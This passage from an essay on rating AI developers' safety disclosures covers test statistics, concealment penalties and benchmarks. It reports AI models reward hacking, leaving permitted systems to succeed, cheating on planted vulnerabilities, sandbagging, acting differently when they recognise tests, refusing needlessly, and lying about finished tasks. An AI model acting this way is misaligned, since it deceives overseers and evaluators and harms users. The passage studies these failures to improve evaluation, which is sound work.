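A model that misbehaves in 45% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through five runs without a failure. Five clean runs therefore rule out only rates above 45%, at the usual level of confidence. The same calculation for other amounts of testing gives:

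| Runs | Failures | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unknown | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |

Under this rating, a developer that ran 300 tests and reported three failures scores better than one that ran five and found none. A developer that published nothing gets 100%, the worst possible score, just as the skeptical buyer in Grossman's model assumes the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. The rater therefore doesn't need a separate rule for silence.

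The method works only if every developer runs the same scenarios. Otherwise, a developer could run 300 tests so easy that no model would fail them. The rater can check whether the scenarios are too easy by running them on a model known to have the fault. If that model passes too, clean results are very little evidence that a developer's model lacks the fault.

### Penalizing concealment without rewarding ignorance

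A rater can keep a concealment penalty from discouraging tests by penalizing avoidable ignorance almost as heavily. Suppose a rater deducts an extra 0.06 from a developer that hid a fault, and an extra 0.05 from one that missed it by skipping a test that most of its competitors run. If the fault comes out, the developer that skipped the test loses only 0.01 less than the one that hid the fault, and it has also missed the chance to repair the fault.

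Rating developers on a standard list of tests could lead them all to run those tests and nothing else. Before May 2025, such a list would probably not have included a test for blackmail. The rater would notice that outsiders were finding most of the new kinds of fault, and could respond by giving credit for tests that aren't on the list.

The other difficulty is proving that a developer knew about a problem. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to define what they want to measure before they test. A rater could go further and ask developers to file a dated list of planned tests. If the system card later covered only nine of ten planned tests, the rater could ask about the tenth without waiting for a leak. Developers could still run unlisted tests, but they would have to hide them from the start.

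### How Gray Swan tests models itself

A rater can also run its own tests. Gray Swan (2026) developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker with the chipmaker Nvidia. Those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how models interact with people. The others include tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) and help with chemical and biological weapons.

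The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan reward hacking benchmark in more detail, though not necessarily the version in the tracker. An agent can complete its task honestly or by crossing a line that the test has declared, such as by leaking a secret or harming other users of a shared service. In one hacking exercise, Beam stayed within the permitted systems in all five runs when it could succeed without leaving them. When it could succeed only by leaving them, it did so in four of five runs.

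An overall rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the tester chooses. Beam crossed the line in 17 of the 79 runs described, or 22%. If each of the eight types of scenario counted equally, the rate would be 29%. Neither figure is wrong, but a rater has to use the same mix of scenarios for every model.

The tracker's reward hacking rates, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, come from a test with 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. Gray Swan's announcement gives a slightly different range for the best models, 0.7% to 9.5%, and lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra. This discrepancy is far smaller than the gap between OpenAI and Google.

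*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark, gives some support for the finding about Google. It plants vulnerabilities in command-line tasks so that a program can check whether an agent exploited them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, cheated far more than the four competitors tested, and increasingly explicit prompts didn't bring its cheating under control.

Outside tests can encourage developers to disclose problems even though they don't reward disclosure. Google didn't have to disclose any problems to receive 62.8%, and OpenAI would have scored 0.8% however many it had published. A developer loses the same points whether or not it publishes its own results, so it might as well publish them and get whatever credit other raters give for disclosure.

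A developer's results can vary greatly between benchmarks and between models. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on prompt injection. Attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.2% for the Google models and 17% for Nvidia's. A rater that reported only one of these benchmarks could make Google look like the safest company or the most dangerous, depending on the benchmark.

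Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest, because it tests models privately for AI developers. It advertises its methods on a page titled *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. The company says it funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts. Nvidia's last place on prompt injection suggests that working with Gray Swan doesn't guarantee a good result. Favoritism would be easier to detect if other testers ran similar benchmarks, because readers could check whether Gray Swan's customers did worse on them.

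### What outside tests miss

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A public tracker couldn't have tested the pre-release model at the time. It also can't show how a company handled an incident, who knew about it, or whether anyone tried to stop the test.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that some of Anthropic's models recognized tests and changed their behavior, and that the company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities. After reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said test awareness might have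 weakened the company's alignment results. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

OpenAI's lead on reward hacking is harder to interpret if its model can tell when it is being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests show. A low score could mean that a model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it suspects a test.

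In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. Tasks from real work may be harder for a model to recognize as a test. Gray Swan can't run this comparison without OpenAI's records, so a rating based only on outside tests would leave it out.

If Gray Swan publishes its scenarios, developers can also train models to do well on them, but nobody else can check scenarios it keeps secret. A rater could publish some scenarios and keep the others private until it replaces them. A model that cheats in 2% of the public scenarios and 20% of equally difficult private ones has probably learned the public ones.

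### Using Anthropic's advice to improve the tests

Anthropic warned in its November post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". As a rated company, Anthropic has an interest in how others test models, but most of its suggestions would make tests harder for every developer to game.

Anthropic recommends measuring harmful answers and needless refusals together. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail a person who needed help. Giving that model a good rating is much the same mistake as giving one to a company that discloses nothing.

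The company also recommends testing whole conversations, because people can extract harmful information gradually. In its tests, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so longer conversations produce more failures. A model with a 2% chance of giving an inappropriate answer at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of 20-turn conversations. Raters should compare models only over conversations of similar length. Otherwise, the developers that test the longest conversations will again appear to have the worst models.

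Many testers use one AI model to grade another's answers. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that such graders may overlook harmful details, prefer longer answers or favor models from the same company. A rater that uses an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI's and Google's models could therefore introduce bias even if neither company tried to influence the result. The rater should compare a sample of the grades with those of human experts and publish how often they disagree.

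### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Even with better tests, readers still depend on a rater's judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field most needs much more concrete evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI and how companies manage that risk. Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

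She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Competitors, who face legal and social obstacles to exchanging details privately, could learn which safety methods work. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the investigators and notice if one had been too friendly to a company.

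A rater should probably base credit for disclosure on how much an outsider could learn from it. A report that gives the scenario, the model version, the number of runs and every failure would earn much more credit than a statement like "Our model showed some deceptive behavior," which would earn little. The rater should meet the same standard by publishing the evidence and reasoning behind each score.

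Cotra accepts that there are limits. Investigators have to remove trade secrets, and METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't publish its prompts. Readers also have to trust that investigators aren't lying. Detailed reports also attract more criticism, so developers may still prefer vague ones unless the extra credit for detail is large enough.

### Stopping developers from collecting credit for trivial faults

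Suppose a rater credits a developer 0.03 for each fault the developer discloses and deducts 0.005 if the fault is trivial. The developer then gains 0.025 each time it reports that its model misspelled a name or got a date wrong. Ten such reports would more than offset a 0.24 deduction for a serious fault.

The rater could make the credit for disclosing a fault always smaller than the deduction for the fault itself, so that no developer gains by reporting more faults. But then a developer that doesn't expect a fault to be discovered can expect a higher score if it doesn't disclose it.

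Giving credit for answering the question solves both problems. A developer gains t for publishing complete evidence on deception, whatever the evidence shows, and loses s for publishing none. Disclosing extra trivial faults earns nothing, and a clean result always scores higher than a bad one. As in the earlier calculation, admitting even the worst fault scores higher than leaving the question blank if t + s is greater than h.

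Scoring disclosure above silence limits how severely a rater can punish an honest developer. A company that admitted its model would help build a biological weapon would have to score higher on that question than a company that said nothing. This is defensible, though some people will find it absurd, because the silent company's model may be just as dangerous. The rater can also mark both models down further if its own tests reveal the danger.

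Developers could still bury one serious finding among 50 minor ones, or disclose faults only in models they have already withdrawn. A rater can ask each company to name its most serious unresolved problem in a current model. If a company names a trivial problem and an outsider later finds something much worse, the rater can compare that finding with the company's dated statement.

### Four developers under three designs

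Four invented developers show how much the choice of design matters. Each has a model that might lie to users about whether it finished a task:

- Alder tested its model, found the fault, published the result, repaired the model and tested it again.
- Birch tested its model, found the fault and published nothing.
- Cedar never tested its model, which has the same fault.
- Dogwood tested its model thoroughly, found nothing and published the results. Its model really doesn't have the fault.

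One rater counts published faults and ranks the company with the fewest first. Another gives three points for publishing tests and results. The combined design has ten points, three of which are for publishing complete evidence. Up to four more depend on what that evidence shows: four if there is no fault, three if a fault was repaired and none if it was not. The last three are for passing the rater's own test of the released model.

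| Developer | Published faults | Transparency alone | Combined, if the rater's test detects the fault | Combined, if the rater's test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Birch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cedar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dogwood | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The fault count ranks Alder last, behind two companies whose models still lie. A rating based on transparency alone ranks Alder and Dogwood joint first, but Alder would have scored the same if it had not repaired the fault. The combined design ranks Dogwood first, Alder a close second, and Birch and Cedar joint last, whether or not the rater's test works.

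Birch and Cedar tie because the rater can't tell that Birch knew. If a leak revealed that it did, a two-point concealment penalty would put Birch at −2, below Cedar.

The one-point gap between Alder and Dogwood gives Alder a reason to keep quiet, even though it looks fair. Alder could repair the model secretly, publish only the tests it ran afterwards and score 10. Giving full marks for a repaired and retested fault would remove that incentive. The rating would then treat a company that trained a faulty model and repaired it the same as one that never had the problem, which seems acceptable if users get equally safe models.

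The rating still has a worse error if Birch can't repair its fault. Birch could admit the fault and score 3, or it could publish nine clean tests, leave out the tenth, and look the same as Dogwood, with a score of 10. Even if the rater canceled all ten points on discovering the omission, Birch would expect a higher score from the misleading report unless the chance of discovery were above 70%. Adding the two-point concealment penalty would lower that threshold only to 58%, and only if the rater could always prove that Birch knew about the fault.
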